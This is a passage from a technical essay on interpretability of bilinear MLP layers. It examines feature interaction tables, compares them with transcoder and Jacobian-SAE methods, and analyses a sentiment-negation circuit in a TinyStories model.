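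The pairwise formula ranked the unseen subsets better than adding separate effects did, for all six behaviours in each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The average rank correlation rose only from 0.978 to 0.996 because adding separate effects already worked well. Adding separate effects worked much less well when Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Including pairs raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779 in that test, but about 39% of the variance remained unexplained.

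For the score of a bilinear layer's output feature, that remainder would be zero. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Ma and colleagues measured effects through all the remaining layers of a model, and their 39% includes some fitting error. Still, their pair coefficients differ in kind from the entries of a bilinear table. When each feature is kept with probability 1/2, the best-fitting coefficient is the double difference averaged over all combinations of the other features. For A and B in the ReLU unit, this average would be −1, although the actual double difference is −2 or 0 depending on C.

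A good additive fit is also weaker evidence against interactions than it may seem. Applying the same procedure to the product of "not" and "bad" gives 6, 0, 0 and 0 for the four subsets, and the best additive formula still explains two thirds of their variance.

### Estimating connections in ordinary MLPs

Most work on feature connections measures how one earlier feature affects one later feature, without a term for pairs of earlier features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed an influential method of this kind. They trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, a small language model, and treated each feature activation as a node in a graph of the computation. They also treated the SAE errors, which made up 1–15% of the variance, as nodes.

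To score the nodes, Marks and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured the model's preference between "is" and "are". A node's indirect effect is the change in that preference when the node takes its value from the other prompt. Computing it exactly takes one run per node, so they approximated it. The approximation that takes the least compute, *attribution patching*, multiplies the gradient by the change in activation and needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all the nodes. It was mostly accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and early in the residual stream, so they used integrated gradients with ten points along the path between the node's two values.

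On a quadratic, changing feature i by Δ changes the score by the gradient times Δ, plus t_ii Δ². Attribution patching leaves out the second term, so its error comes only from the self-interaction. A single gradient taken halfway along the path would give the exact effect. Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten points, which include the start of the path but not the end. With zero as the replacement value, this would give "not" and "bad" 2.7 each instead of 3.

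Edge weights also use gradients. Each weight is the product of the change in the earlier feature, the gradient of the later feature with respect to the earlier one, and the gradient of the final measure with respect to the later feature. If we drew such a graph for our small layer, "not" and "bad" would each have an edge to "not bad". The graph would look the same if the layer added the two features, or if either one were enough. The edge weights alone therefore don't show whether the layer computes an AND, though someone could test for one by removing both features.

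The circuits were small enough to inspect. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This comparison somewhat favours features, because each error node counts as one node but is a whole vector, and removing the error nodes in the residual stream badly damaged the model. Marks and colleagues also left the earliest layers out of the evaluation because features there often respond to specific words that differ between the discovery and test prompts.

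#### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, objected that such connections hold only for the inputs used to compute them. Suppose patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. English surnames might activate that later feature too, and on another input the Polish feature might have no effect. Averaging over many inputs doesn't solve this, because it loses information about individual inputs.

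Their alternative is to replace the MLP layer with a *transcoder*, a much wider ReLU layer trained to reproduce the MLP's output with few active units. Each unit has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, like an SAE feature. For two transcoders in different layers, the direct contribution of feature i in the earlier one to the input of feature m in the later one is

z_i (d_i · e_m),

where d_i is the earlier feature's decoder direction and e_m the later feature's encoder direction. The dot product is the same for every input, and z_i gives its importance on the current one.

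This resembles the separation of weights and activations in a bilinear table, but the formula is linear, so any conjunction has to come from a unit's threshold. A transcoder unit that computes ReLU(z_not + z_bad − 1) is an AND when both activations are 0 or 1. At other values it can differ from the product z_not · z_bad. It outputs 4 when "not" is 2 and "bad" is 3, and 1 when "not" is 2 and "bad" is 0. A trained transcoder could combine several units to fit the product better, but the formula would still express each unit's inputs as a sum.

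Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without knowing which method had produced each feature, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features. In a fairly demanding test, they inferred from circuits that one feature in GPT-2 small responded to semicolons in academic citations, and confirmed it only afterward by reading the activating text. But a transcoder only approximates the MLP, and their circuits treat attention patterns as fixed.

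Later methods correct for the approximation one prompt at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a version that adds each transcoder's error back in, so that the modified model behaves exactly like the original, but only on the given input. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) explains that also freezing the attention patterns and normalisation denominators makes direct effects between features linear and exact. These effects are exact only for a single prompt, whereas an entry of a bilinear table is the same for every prompt.

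*Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that when transcoder connections are read from the weights alone, meaningful ones are hard to distinguish from noise, and it keeps only those much larger than the rest. Some of these still do not hold in every context. The same difficulty should arise in bilinear tables, because overlapping directions produce nonzero entries there too.

A more basic worry is that transcoder features may not correspond to anything in the MLP. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features in late layers closely match a single MLP neuron. In the Gemma 3 models, these made up 58–83% of late-layer feature activations. The remaining features varied more between training runs, and their gradients did not match the MLP's. Many of them were still interpretable, so a feature can have a sensible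 label and fixed weights without matching any stable part of the original layer.

#### Jacobian SAEs

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the original MLP and changed the SAEs instead. They trained one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output, with a penalty on the absolute values of the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output feature with respect to each input feature. The loss is the reconstruction error of both SAEs plus

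(λ/k²) Σ_i Σ_j |∂z_i(out)/∂z_j(in)|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full Jacobian is enormous, with about a trillion entries for a typical batch. But with TopK SAEs, only derivatives between active features matter. With k = 32, that leaves 1,024 per token, and training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

On Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives. At well-chosen values of λ, reconstruction was only slightly worse, and automated interpretability scores were about the same. Derivatives were also sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, which suggests that some of the sparsity reflects what the models learned.

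A derivative describes only the effect of a small change, so Farnik and colleagues tested a large one. They subtracted 1 from an input feature's activation (the median activation was 2.5) and compared the resulting change in an output feature with the change expected from the derivative. The two changes nearly matched for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. The researchers concluded that the map from input features to output features is mostly linear.

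The test does not support that conclusion about interactions. The product z_not z_bad is linear in "not" when "bad" is fixed, so lowering "not" from 2 to 1 changes the score by −3, exactly as its derivative of 3 predicts. A layer made entirely of ANDs would therefore always pass the test, even though the derivative for "not" falls to zero when "bad" is absent. In any bilinear layer, the gradient estimate for changing one feature differs from the actual effect only because of the self-interaction t_ii. Changing two features at once would better test whether they act separately.

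Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, checked whether Jacobian SAEs make it possible to keep fewer connections. They ranked the connections between two SAEs by integrated gradients, removed the weakest first, and measured how far the model's predictions drifted. In a four-layer toy model trained on Shakespeare, Jacobian SAEs did 8.5% better than TopK SAEs overall. The gain came from the two middle layers, while the first and last layers did worse. (The first layer's score was much worse in relative terms but contributed little to the total, and the penalty was probably poorly tuned there.)

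Pearce and colleagues argue that methods based on gradients or transcoders may fail on inputs unlike those used to build them, and may miss nonlinear computation. The calculations above support the point about nonlinearity. Their claim about unfamiliar inputs is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing the circuits that different methods find in the same model.

### What "exact" does not cover

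If the actual input is x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and e its error, then

xᵀQx = x̂ᵀQx̂ + 2x̂ᵀQe + eᵀQe.

The table covers only the first term. Suppose the SAE reconstructs (2, 3) when the true input is (2.3, 3.3). The squared length of the error is 1.1% of the input's, but the true output is 7.59 and the table gives 6. The middle term accounts for 1.5 of the missing 1.59. An error in a direction the layer ignores would not change the output, so we cannot tell from the size of the reconstruction error alone how wrong a particular score will be.

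Errors in real SAEs are larger. Pearce and colleagues report a normalised squared error of 0.15 to 0.17 for SAEs on the MLP output of their largest model. If an input SAE's squared error were 15% of the squared length of its input x, the error e would be about 39% as long as x. One could treat e as an extra feature, as Marks and colleagues do with their error nodes, but its direction differs for every token, so its interactions would need recomputing each time. The output SAE's reconstruction error does not affect the scores, because each score is a linear function of the layer's actual output.

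Normalisation is a further complication. Transformers usually rescale a token's vector before passing it to an MLP layer. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by s, the square root of the mean of its squared entries, and then multiplies each coordinate by a trained constant. The constants can go into W and V. If the SAE describes the vector before this step, the score without offsets becomes

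(1/s²) Σ_i Σ_j t_ij z_i z_j.

All of a token's interactions scale by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change, but comparing strengths between tokens requires s.

The factor also lets unrelated features affect the score. For example, the toy model's vector could have a third coordinate that the layer ignores. With "not" at 2, "bad" at 3 and the new coordinate at 0, s² is 13/3 and the score is 1.38. Setting the new coordinate to 5 lowers the score to 0.47, although the table is unchanged. A double difference measured by changing features before normalisation would include this effect, so anyone checking the table by patching has to hold s fixed or make the changes after normalisation. Training the SAE on the normalised vector removes the factor from the formula, but the feature activations then depend on s. In early experiments on image classifiers, Pearce and colleagues got similar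 results when they included normalisation layers in their decomposition, but they left these layers out of the models they reported.

TopK keeps only the highest-scoring output features, so removing a pair of input features can activate an output feature whose score the pair does not affect, by lowering another feature's score below it. Patching experiments meant to check the table should therefore compare scores rather than activations.

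Finally, the table describes only one layer and leaves out attention. Feeding the output of one bilinear layer into another gives products of up to four features, and the number of possible terms grows quickly with depth. Pearce and colleagues decomposed a two-layer digit classifier by repeating the eigenvector calculation from the output backwards, but they doubted that this would be useful on its own for large models or realistic models with attention. Later layers may also not use an output feature, or may cancel it, so a pair can have a large entry in the table and still make little difference to the next word. To measure that difference, one has to remove the output feature, or the pair's contribution to it, and see how the model's prediction changes.

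## The sentiment negation circuit in a TinyStories model

Pearce and colleagues work through one feature table from a trained language model in detail. Like the toy layer above, it concerns negation, but this layer acts on the word "not" itself rather than detecting the finished phrase "not bad". It changes which words the model predicts will come next.

### The model and its dictionaries

The model has six layers, vectors of width 512 and about 33 million parameters. Its MLP layers are bilinear, with 2,048 hidden units each and no biases. Pearce and colleagues trained it on about 2 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories in simple English. They used a cleaned version because about 20% of the original stories were exact duplicates and some contained strings of stray symbols. Their tokenizer ignores capitals and has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It splits "didn't"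 into "didn", an apostrophe and "t", so many negations end with the token "t".

Using bilinear layers raised the loss only slightly at this size. After the same number of passes through the data, a six-layer model reached a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with ReLU-gated layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU layers. After the same training time, the three losses were within 0.001 of each other.

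The SAEs are the TopK dictionaries introduced earlier, with 2,048 features and k = 30. One set is for the MLP layers' inputs and another is for their outputs. Each SAE was trained on about 150 million tokens. An appendix labels the input SAEs "resid_mid", which usually means the residual stream before normalisation. If it does here, the factor 1/s² from the previous section applies.

### Two opposite output features

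The circuit has two output features in layer 4, numbers 1882 and 1179. Both are active on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". Feature 1882 makes positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next, so Pearce and colleagues call it the *not-good* feature, after the phrase it helps to complete. Feature 1179, which they call the *not-bad* feature, does the same for negative words such as "bad", "hurt" and "sad".

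The not-good and not-bad features activate most strongly on different kinds of stories. In one excerpt for the not-good feature, a mother tells her daughter to stay away from a ladder because it is "not safe". In others, a train stuck in a hole is "not happy", and a sick boy "never" recovers. The situation is bad, so the word after the negation has to be something desirable. The excerpts for the not-bad feature come from happier moments, such as one in which a friendly bee would "not hurt" anyone. Three of its six excerpts are variations on not minding something.

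The decoder directions of the two features have a cosine similarity of −0.975, so they are about 13 degrees from exact opposites. The interaction table depends instead on the encoder directions, for which Pearce and colleagues give no cosine similarity. If the encoder directions are also nearly opposite, one feature's interaction matrix is roughly the negative of the other's, and a single set of interactions explains both features. That seems likely, since each encoder direction started out equal to its decoder direction, but the published analysis covers only the not-good feature.

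### The fifteen largest interactions

For the not-good feature, Pearce and colleagues plot the part of the table that contains the 15 largest interactions. All 15 are much larger than a typical cross-interaction (the standard deviation is 0.004). Input features that promote negative words have strong positive interactions with features for negation. Both kinds have weak self-interactions, so neither can activate the not-good feature alone. One input feature that promotes positive words has negative interactions with the negation features. The pattern is the same as in the toy table, but with several features in place of each single one.

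An appendix lists 13 input features with short labels and three story excerpts each. Every excerpt seems to stop about six tokens after the feature's peak, which makes it possible to work out roughly where each feature is most active. Grouped that way, the features look like this:

| Situation at the feature's peak | Labels given by Pearce and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Something bad has happened or is about to | crashing and breaking (326), dangerous actions (1376), nervous / worried (1636), negative attribute (123), a bad turn (990), inability / failure (1929), bad ending (947) |
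| The current word is a negation or close to one | negation of attribute (240), inability to perform physical actions (766), avoiding bad things (1604), positive ending (1395) |
| A good quality comes next | being positive (882) |
| A body part comes next | body parts (491) |

Some labels are misleading. "Positive ending" sounds like a sentiment feature, but two of the feature's three peaks fall on "longer" in "no longer scared" and on "without" in "without mud". The "avoiding bad things" feature peaks on the negation in phrases such as "would not break".

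The grouping also helps with a contradiction in the paper. One paragraph describes the features plotted as blue squares as promoting negative words, and the next calls them positive-sentiment features. The first description is almost certainly right, because the paper counts only one positive-sentiment feature among the top interactions and plots it as an orange triangle. In the appendix, only "being positive" is clearly a positive-sentiment feature. The signs of the interactions also support this reading. If the squares stood for positive sentiment, their positive interactions with negation would activate the not-good feature in happy contexts, where the excerpts show the not-bad feature instead. The appendix doesn't match its 13 features to symbols, so the membership of each group is a reconstruction.

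The "body parts" feature fits none of the groups. Its excerpts mention pressing soil with hands, poking a magazine with a foot and pinching a spider, and it activates most strongly on the "their", "his" or "her" before the body part. Perhaps such scenes in children's stories tend to precede an injury. Another possibility is that the feature's direction merely overlaps with those of the sentiment features, which would make its interaction interference.

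The layer's input features already mix negation with its context, so the layer does more than combine a plain "not" with a plain "bad". The "avoiding bad things" feature is active on "not" before words like "hurt" and "break", and the "inability to perform physical actions" feature is active on "not" after an injury. Earlier layers seem to have drawn part of this distinction, and layer 4 may be sharpening it.

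### What the two eigenvectors do

The interaction matrix of the not-good feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. These are close to the equal and opposite eigenvalues that an AND between orthogonal directions would have. By the earlier formula for overlapping directions, they correspond to a product of two directions with a cosine of −0.03, which puts the directions within two degrees of perpendicular.

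Pearce and colleagues plot each input feature's cosine similarity with the two eigenvectors. In an example with invented numbers, the negative-sentiment features add 2 to the input's component along each eigenvector, while negation adds 2 along the positive eigenvector and −2 along the negative one. Positive sentiment points the opposite way from negative sentiment, so it adds −2 along each.

| Active features | Along the positive eigenvector | Along the negative eigenvector | Output from the two eigenvectors |
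|---|---|---|---|
| negative sentiment | 2 | 2 | −0.16 |
| negation | 2 | −2 | −0.16 |
| negative sentiment, negation | 4 | 0 | 9.92 |
| positive sentiment, negation | 0 | −4 | −10.56 |

As in the toy layer, one feature alone activates both eigenvectors, and their contributions of 2.48 and −2.64 nearly cancel. Negative sentiment and negation together activate only the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue, which contributes 0.62 × 4² = 9.92. Positive sentiment and negation together activate only the other eigenvector, so the score falls sharply. If the not-bad feature has nearly the opposite encoder direction, its score rises as this one falls.

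The groups in the plot also line up with two directions that do not come from an SAE: the difference between the model's output directions for "bad" and "good", and the layer's input when the text is only "not". This supports the labels, which otherwise depend on reading a few excerpts.

The large entries in the table are therefore not separate findings. For example, suppose a negative-sentiment feature has a cosine of 0.4 with both eigenvectors, and a negation feature has a cosine of 0.4 with one and −0.4 with the other. These eigenvectors alone contribute (0.62 + 0.66) × 0.16, or about 0.20, to the interaction between the two features, but only −0.006 to each feature's interaction with itself. Any two features with similar cosines will show the same pattern.

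A product of two negative factors is also positive, which an AND does not allow for. An input with positive sentiment and a negative component along the negation direction would therefore raise the not-good score, even though nothing in the text is negated. SAE activations can't be negative, but a feature's direction can easily point partly away from negation. Pearce and colleagues do not report whether such inputs occur. Those inputs would be a natural place to look for failures of the AND description.

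A large negative eigenvalue can also occur without an AND. In the one-layer model from the first version of their paper, Pearce and colleagues found a strong negative eigenvector for the output "swim" that responded to swimming-related words and made "swim" less likely. The same pattern appeared for many other outputs. They suspected that these eigenvectors cancelled crude word associations already in the residual stream, so that the MLP layer could replace them with better predictions. In the negation circuit, the evidence for an AND is the near-equal size of the two eigenvalues together with the positions of the features.

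#### How much the two eigenvectors explain

To test how well the two eigenvectors capture the feature's behaviour, Pearce and colleagues calculated 0.62(v₁·x)² − 0.66(v₂·x)² for each token and compared it with the activation of the not-good feature. They report a correlation of 0.66, rising to 0.76 "at large activation values", conditioned on the feature being active. The wording is slightly ambiguous, but the condition most likely applies only to the 0.76, because their next experiment also focuses on large activations by restricting the calculation to active tokens, with no further cut-off. The 0.66 would then cover all tokens, including the many on which TopK sets the activation to zero.

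A correlation of 0.76 means that a straight-line fit explains about 58% of the variance in the feature's strength when it is active, and a correlation of 0.66 means it explains about 44%. The input SAE's reconstruction error can't explain the rest, because the eigenvectors act on the layer's actual input. With all 512 eigenvectors, the formula would match the activation on every active token, apart from a constant offset, so the 42% left unexplained in the first case comes from the other 510, each of them small. These may contain further conditions on when to predict a good word after "not", or they may be mostly interference.

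### Why opposite features might share a line

Logan Riggs suggested in 2026 that gated layers favour putting opposite features on a shared direction. Each hidden unit has one output direction, a column of P. In a bilinear layer, the unit's value is a product of two numbers, so it can be positive or negative and move the output either way along that column. One column can therefore represent two meanings that never occur together. A ReLU unit's value is never negative, so it can move the output only one way, and the opposite meaning needs a second unit.

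The negation circuit fits this description well. When a negation is present, the sign of the sentiment determines whether the product points towards "not good" or "not bad", and both are rarely needed in the same sentence.

Riggs extends the remark to SwiGLU, where it holds less strongly. A SwiGLU unit multiplies Swish(x_gate) by x_in (*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, 2025). Swish never falls below about −0.28, so a strongly negative gate mostly turns the unit off. When the gate is clearly positive, x_in determines the output's sign, whereas in a bilinear unit either factor can reverse it. A SwiGLU unit could still handle this circuit naturally, with negation as the gate and sentiment as x_in.

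However, the remark concerns single hidden units, and the eigenvectors combine contributions from all 2,048. Pearce and colleagues do not show whether a few units do most of the multiplying or hundreds each do a little. The presence of two dictionary entries also has an explanation that does not depend on the layer. When activations can't be negative, the two ends of a line need separate entries, as with "good" and "bad" in the toy dictionary. *AbsTopK* (2025) makes the same point about positive and negative sentiment. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial data containing pairs of opposite, mutually exclusive features. An ordinary SAE learned a separate decoder direction for each feature, while a version that allowed signed activations needed only one per pair.

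That explains why the dictionary has two entries, but not why the model put the two meanings on one line. Gating is not necessary for opposite pairs, since *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found many nearly opposite pairs in SAEs trained on GPT-2, whose MLP layers have no gates, as well as in SAEs trained on Gemma, whose MLP layers do. When the researchers removed the directions spanned by such features from Gemma's activations and trained a new SAE, few features of this type reappeared, so the directions seem to be a property of the model.

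A bilinear architecture could still make opposite feature pairs more common. Sun and colleagues studied features active on more than 10% of tokens, and the tendency to form pairs was strongest above 30%. Negation is surely rarer than that in children's stories. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) predicts that a non-negative SAE splits a single variable into two opposite features only if the variable is active more than half the time. The not-good and not-bad features look more like two separate rare features that point in opposite directions than one variable split in two. A fair test of Riggs's idea would be to train a ReLU model and a bilinear model on the same stories, fit the same SAEs to both, and count the opposite pairs among rare features.

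### The missing causal test

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they "cherry-pick" this circuit, and they report no experiment that removes it. Their evidence is the interactions, the story excerpts, the positions of the features and the two correlations. They compute the interactions directly from the weights, so there is little doubt that the layer multiplies negation by sentiment. It remains unclear whether this product affects the next word as much as their description implies.

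The paper describes the circuit as flipping the boost from negative words to positive ones. But a layer only adds to the residual stream, which already favours bad words in a bad situation. To flip the prediction, the not-good feature has to outweigh that preference, alone or with help from later layers. Otherwise it only weakens the preference. Word probabilities before and after the layer would show which happens, but the paper does not include them.

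Later layers could also undo the effect. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that ordinary language models have working mechanisms for negation, but that other mechanisms in later layers often overshadow them. According to *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), geometric separation alone does not establish that two groups of directions have different causal roles. That paper tests for causal roles by intervening on learned subspaces and checking the results on held-out predictions. Likewise, the neat groups in the eigenvector plot do not by themselves establish different causal roles.

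One could test the circuit on pairs of prompts such as "the ladder was old and shaky. it was not" and "the ladder was new and strong. it was not". For each prompt, the test would measure the model's average score for "good", "safe" and "nice" minus its average score for "bad", "hurt" and "sad". The simplest intervention is to subtract the not-good feature's contribution from the layer's output at "not" and run the remaining layers. If the circuit works as described, this difference should fall on the first prompt and barely change on the second, where the feature should be inactive.

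A bilinear layer also allows a more precise intervention. The joint contribution of input features i and j to the layer's output is the vector

z_i z_j P[(Wd_i) ⊙ (Vd_j) + (Wd_j) ⊙ (Vd_i)].

Subtracting the interaction term for every pair of an active negation feature and an active sentiment feature removes their products but leaves the features' other effects intact. The sentiment features stay in the residual stream and still promote bad words directly. Deleting the sentiment features from the stream would also remove this direct effect, making the result hard to interpret.

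The intervention needs controls because almost any large change to a small model will disturb its predictions. One could subtract vectors of the same length for other pairs of active features, and repeat the intervention on sentences without negation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes a measure called ablation specificity, the change in the intended target divided by the average change in everything else. A ratio near 1 means the intervention did only general damage. The paper also warns that the sign of a direction matters in an intervention, even when a comparison of directions ignores it. The two features here point in nearly opposite directions, so subtracting too much of one has nearly the same effect as adding the other.

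A further experiment could trace the whole path from the sentiment features to the next-word prediction. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) removes a set of emotion features in one layer, restores a set in a later layer to its original activations, and measures how much of the lost prediction this recovers. A similar experiment here would remove the sentiment features from the MLP layer's input only, then restore the not-good feature in its output. Recovering most of the preference for good words would mean that the effect runs mainly through that feature, while recovering little would mean that the layer also uses sentiment in ways the 15 interactions leave out.

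Steering, which adds a feature's direction instead of removing it, is easier but gives weaker evidence. Sun and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B towards each end of several pairs of opposites and counted how often a language model judge changed its verdict on the text in the intended direction. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) steers models with a weighted sum of decoder directions for negation features, scaled to the same length as a rival method's steering vector for a fair comparison. If adding the not-good direction at "not" turned "not hurt" into "not safe", that would show that later layers can respond to the direction, but not that the model normally relies on it.

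Attention must carry information about the story's mood from earlier words to the word "not", but none of these tests would explain how. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traces such routes in an ordinary model by patching individual layers and attention heads, and the same method would work here. Even if the full route were known, this would be only one circuit, chosen for its clarity, in a layer with 2,048 output features.

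## How well a few directions predict output features in three language models

In the negation circuit, two eigenvectors account for much of one output feature's behaviour. To find out how common this is, Pearce and colleagues repeated the calculation in three bilinear language models, for the output features of one MLP layer about two thirds of the way through each model. They used the TinyStories model and two models, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, that they trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text.

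As before, they predicted each output feature's activation from the largest eigenvectors of its interaction matrix and correlated the prediction with the true activation. This time they used only the tokens on which the feature was active.

With one eigenvector per feature, the average correlation was about 0.65, and it rose steadily with more eigenvectors. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. The first version of the paper, which covered only the TinyStories model, reported an average of 0.67 with one eigenvector and 69% of features above 0.75 with two.

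These correlations are high for so few directions. The TinyStories model's interaction matrices have 512 eigenvectors. If all 512 terms varied independently and by the same amount, two of them would give a correlation of √(2/512), or about 0.06. The negation feature's correlation of 0.76 is just above the 0.75 threshold, so the circuit that Pearce and colleagues picked for its clarity is not unusual by this measure. However, a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained, and 31% of features in the TinyStories model had lower correlations than that.

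### What the correlation leaves out

In the TinyStories model, 30 of 2,048 features are active at a time, so the average feature is active on about 1.5% of tokens. The survey covers only the tokens where a feature is active, so it can't detect false positives, where the eigenvectors predict a strong activation but the feature is off.

Counting only tokens where the output feature is active matters most for ANDs. In the toy layer, suppose "not" and "bad" are both active at strength 1, then 2, then 3. The true output is 1, 4 and 9, and the positive eigenvector's term, ¼(x₁ + x₂)², gives the same values, so the correlation is perfect. If "not" is active alone at strength 4, the positive eigenvector predicts 4 but the true output is 0. The measure excludes that token because the output feature is off. Much of the negative eigenvector's correction happens on such excluded tokens, so an average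 correlation of 0.65 with one eigenvector is compatible with a layer full of ANDs, even though no single eigenvector can compute one.

Pearce and colleagues made the restriction to focus on large activations, which they consider more meaningful. In the first version, they also correlated the prediction with the feature's score before TopK, on all tokens. Those correlations were generally lower, which they attributed to the many tokens with low scores. On such tokens, the two largest terms are often small, and the sum of the other 510 can easily outweigh them.

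The fit is also worse for features with low activations, partly because of how the tokens were selected. When the top two eigenvectors contribute little, a feature can reach the top 30 only if the remaining eigenvectors contribute enough. Tokens near the threshold therefore include disproportionately many cases that the approximation gets wrong.

A few very large activations can also dominate a correlation. Suppose the prediction and the activation are unrelated on nine tokens, each with a standard deviation of 1, and on a tenth token both are 10 above their averages over the first nine. The correlation across all ten is then 0.91. That may be acceptable to someone who cares mainly about the strongest activations, but it shows little about how well the ordinary ones are predicted.

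Finally, correlation ignores scale and constant shifts. If the true activations are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the predictions are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1. But the predictions have a mean squared error of 7.5, while guessing the average activation of 5 every time would give an error of 5. Ignoring a constant shift is reasonable, since the output SAE's offset adds a constant to every score that the eigenvectors don't include. But a high correlation does not show that the truncated matrix could replace the full one in the model, which would require a separate test of the model's prediction loss.

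The way the method chooses directions may, however, lower the correlations. It keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues, which best approximate the matrix but not necessarily its output on real text. An eigenvalue of 0.1 contributes 1.6 when the input's component along its eigenvector is 4, whereas an eigenvalue of 0.6 contributes 0.6 when the component is 1. Choosing two directions by how well they predict activations could only raise the correlations, but it would give up the independence from data that makes the weights attractive.

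### Longer SAE training changes the answer

Pearce and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on how long the SAE is trained. They trained five SAEs on the MLP output of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before. From the first SAE to the last, the mean correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the normalised squared error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

In the SAEs with less training, the correlations were bimodal, which the averages don't show. A few eigenvectors predicted one group of features well and another group poorly. Longer training shifted the distribution towards high correlations.

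The language model was the same throughout, including its W, V and P, so its bilinear tensor did not change. Only the SAE's encoder directions and each feature's set of active tokens differed, and these differences moved the average from "hardly any relation" to "fairly good".

A poor encoder direction can make the approximation less accurate. The interaction matrix is linear in the output direction, so if an undertrained feature has the encoder direction 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂, its matrix is 0.8Q₁ + 0.6Q₂. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ each describe an AND, with eigenvalues of 1/2 and −1/2, and the four input directions are orthogonal. The mixture then has eigenvalues of ±0.4 and ±0.3, and its top two eigenvectors capture only the AND from Q₁. If further training separates u₁ and u₂ into different features, two eigenvectors are enough for each feature.

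Reconstruction error can level off while an SAE's feature directions are still changing. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was usually close to the reference by 25 million tokens. They counted a feature as recovered only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same reference feature with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of recovered features was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

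At 5 million tokens, the average cosine similarity between matched decoder directions was 0.45. If an encoder direction were equally far from its final position, its interaction matrix would be 0.45 times the final matrix plus 0.89 times the matrix of an unrelated direction. It is therefore unsurprising that a few eigenvectors predict output features poorly early in training.

### Is the simplicity in the layer or in the dictionary?

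The optimistic interpretation is that the layer computes many of its outputs from a few input directions, and a better dictionary reveals this. A good argument for this interpretation is that an SAE learns only from the layer's output vectors, not from W, V or P, and its loss does not reward low rank. If its features nevertheless correspond to low-rank matrices, the outputs and the weights provide independent evidence of the same structure.

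However, the search for sparse features could favour low-rank directions even in a layer with no meaningful structure. SAE training favours directions along which the output is usually small and occasionally large. A sum of hundreds of comparable terms tends to follow a bell curve, while a product of two numbers is close to zero most of the time and has long tails. A bilinear layer with random weights would be a useful control. If SAEs trained on its output also reached correlations near 0.6, the survey would be much weaker evidence of meaningful structure.

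The measured structure may also depend partly on the particular dictionary, because well-trained SAEs don't all find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They used the same strict test of encoder and decoder similarity that Ghosh and colleagues later adopted. For an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, 42% of features appeared in both SAEs. For an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% did. TopK SAEs, the type Pearce and colleagues use, varied more between runs than ReLU SAEs. Many of the unmatched features were still interpretable.

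An entry t_oij in the feature table involves one output feature and two input features, so it reappears under a new seed only if all three do. If each reappears independently with probability 0.42, about 7% of cross-interactions survive. The share is probably higher for the interactions that matter most, because frequently active features tend to be more stable. A change of seed affects the eigenvector survey less, because the survey depends only on the output dictionary. When an output feature recurs, Q and its eigenvectors are nearly unchanged.

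More training makes SAE features more likely to reappear across seeds, up to a point. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing, using a looser test that compares only decoder directions. The average was about 0.75. Cubing that gives a 42% chance that all three features in a cross-interaction reappear. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell and then settled at about 8%. These unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or next-word prediction.

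Their features also fell mostly into two groups, one that recurred in nearly every run and a smaller one that almost never did. A useful check would be whether these match the two groups in the SAE training experiment. If the features that a few eigenvectors predict well also recur across seeds, that would be strong evidence for structure in the layer. If seed-dependent features were just as low-rank, the correlation would reflect the kind of features SAEs tend to find more than the layer's structure. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar control for stability. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared, while automated interpretability scores could stay high.

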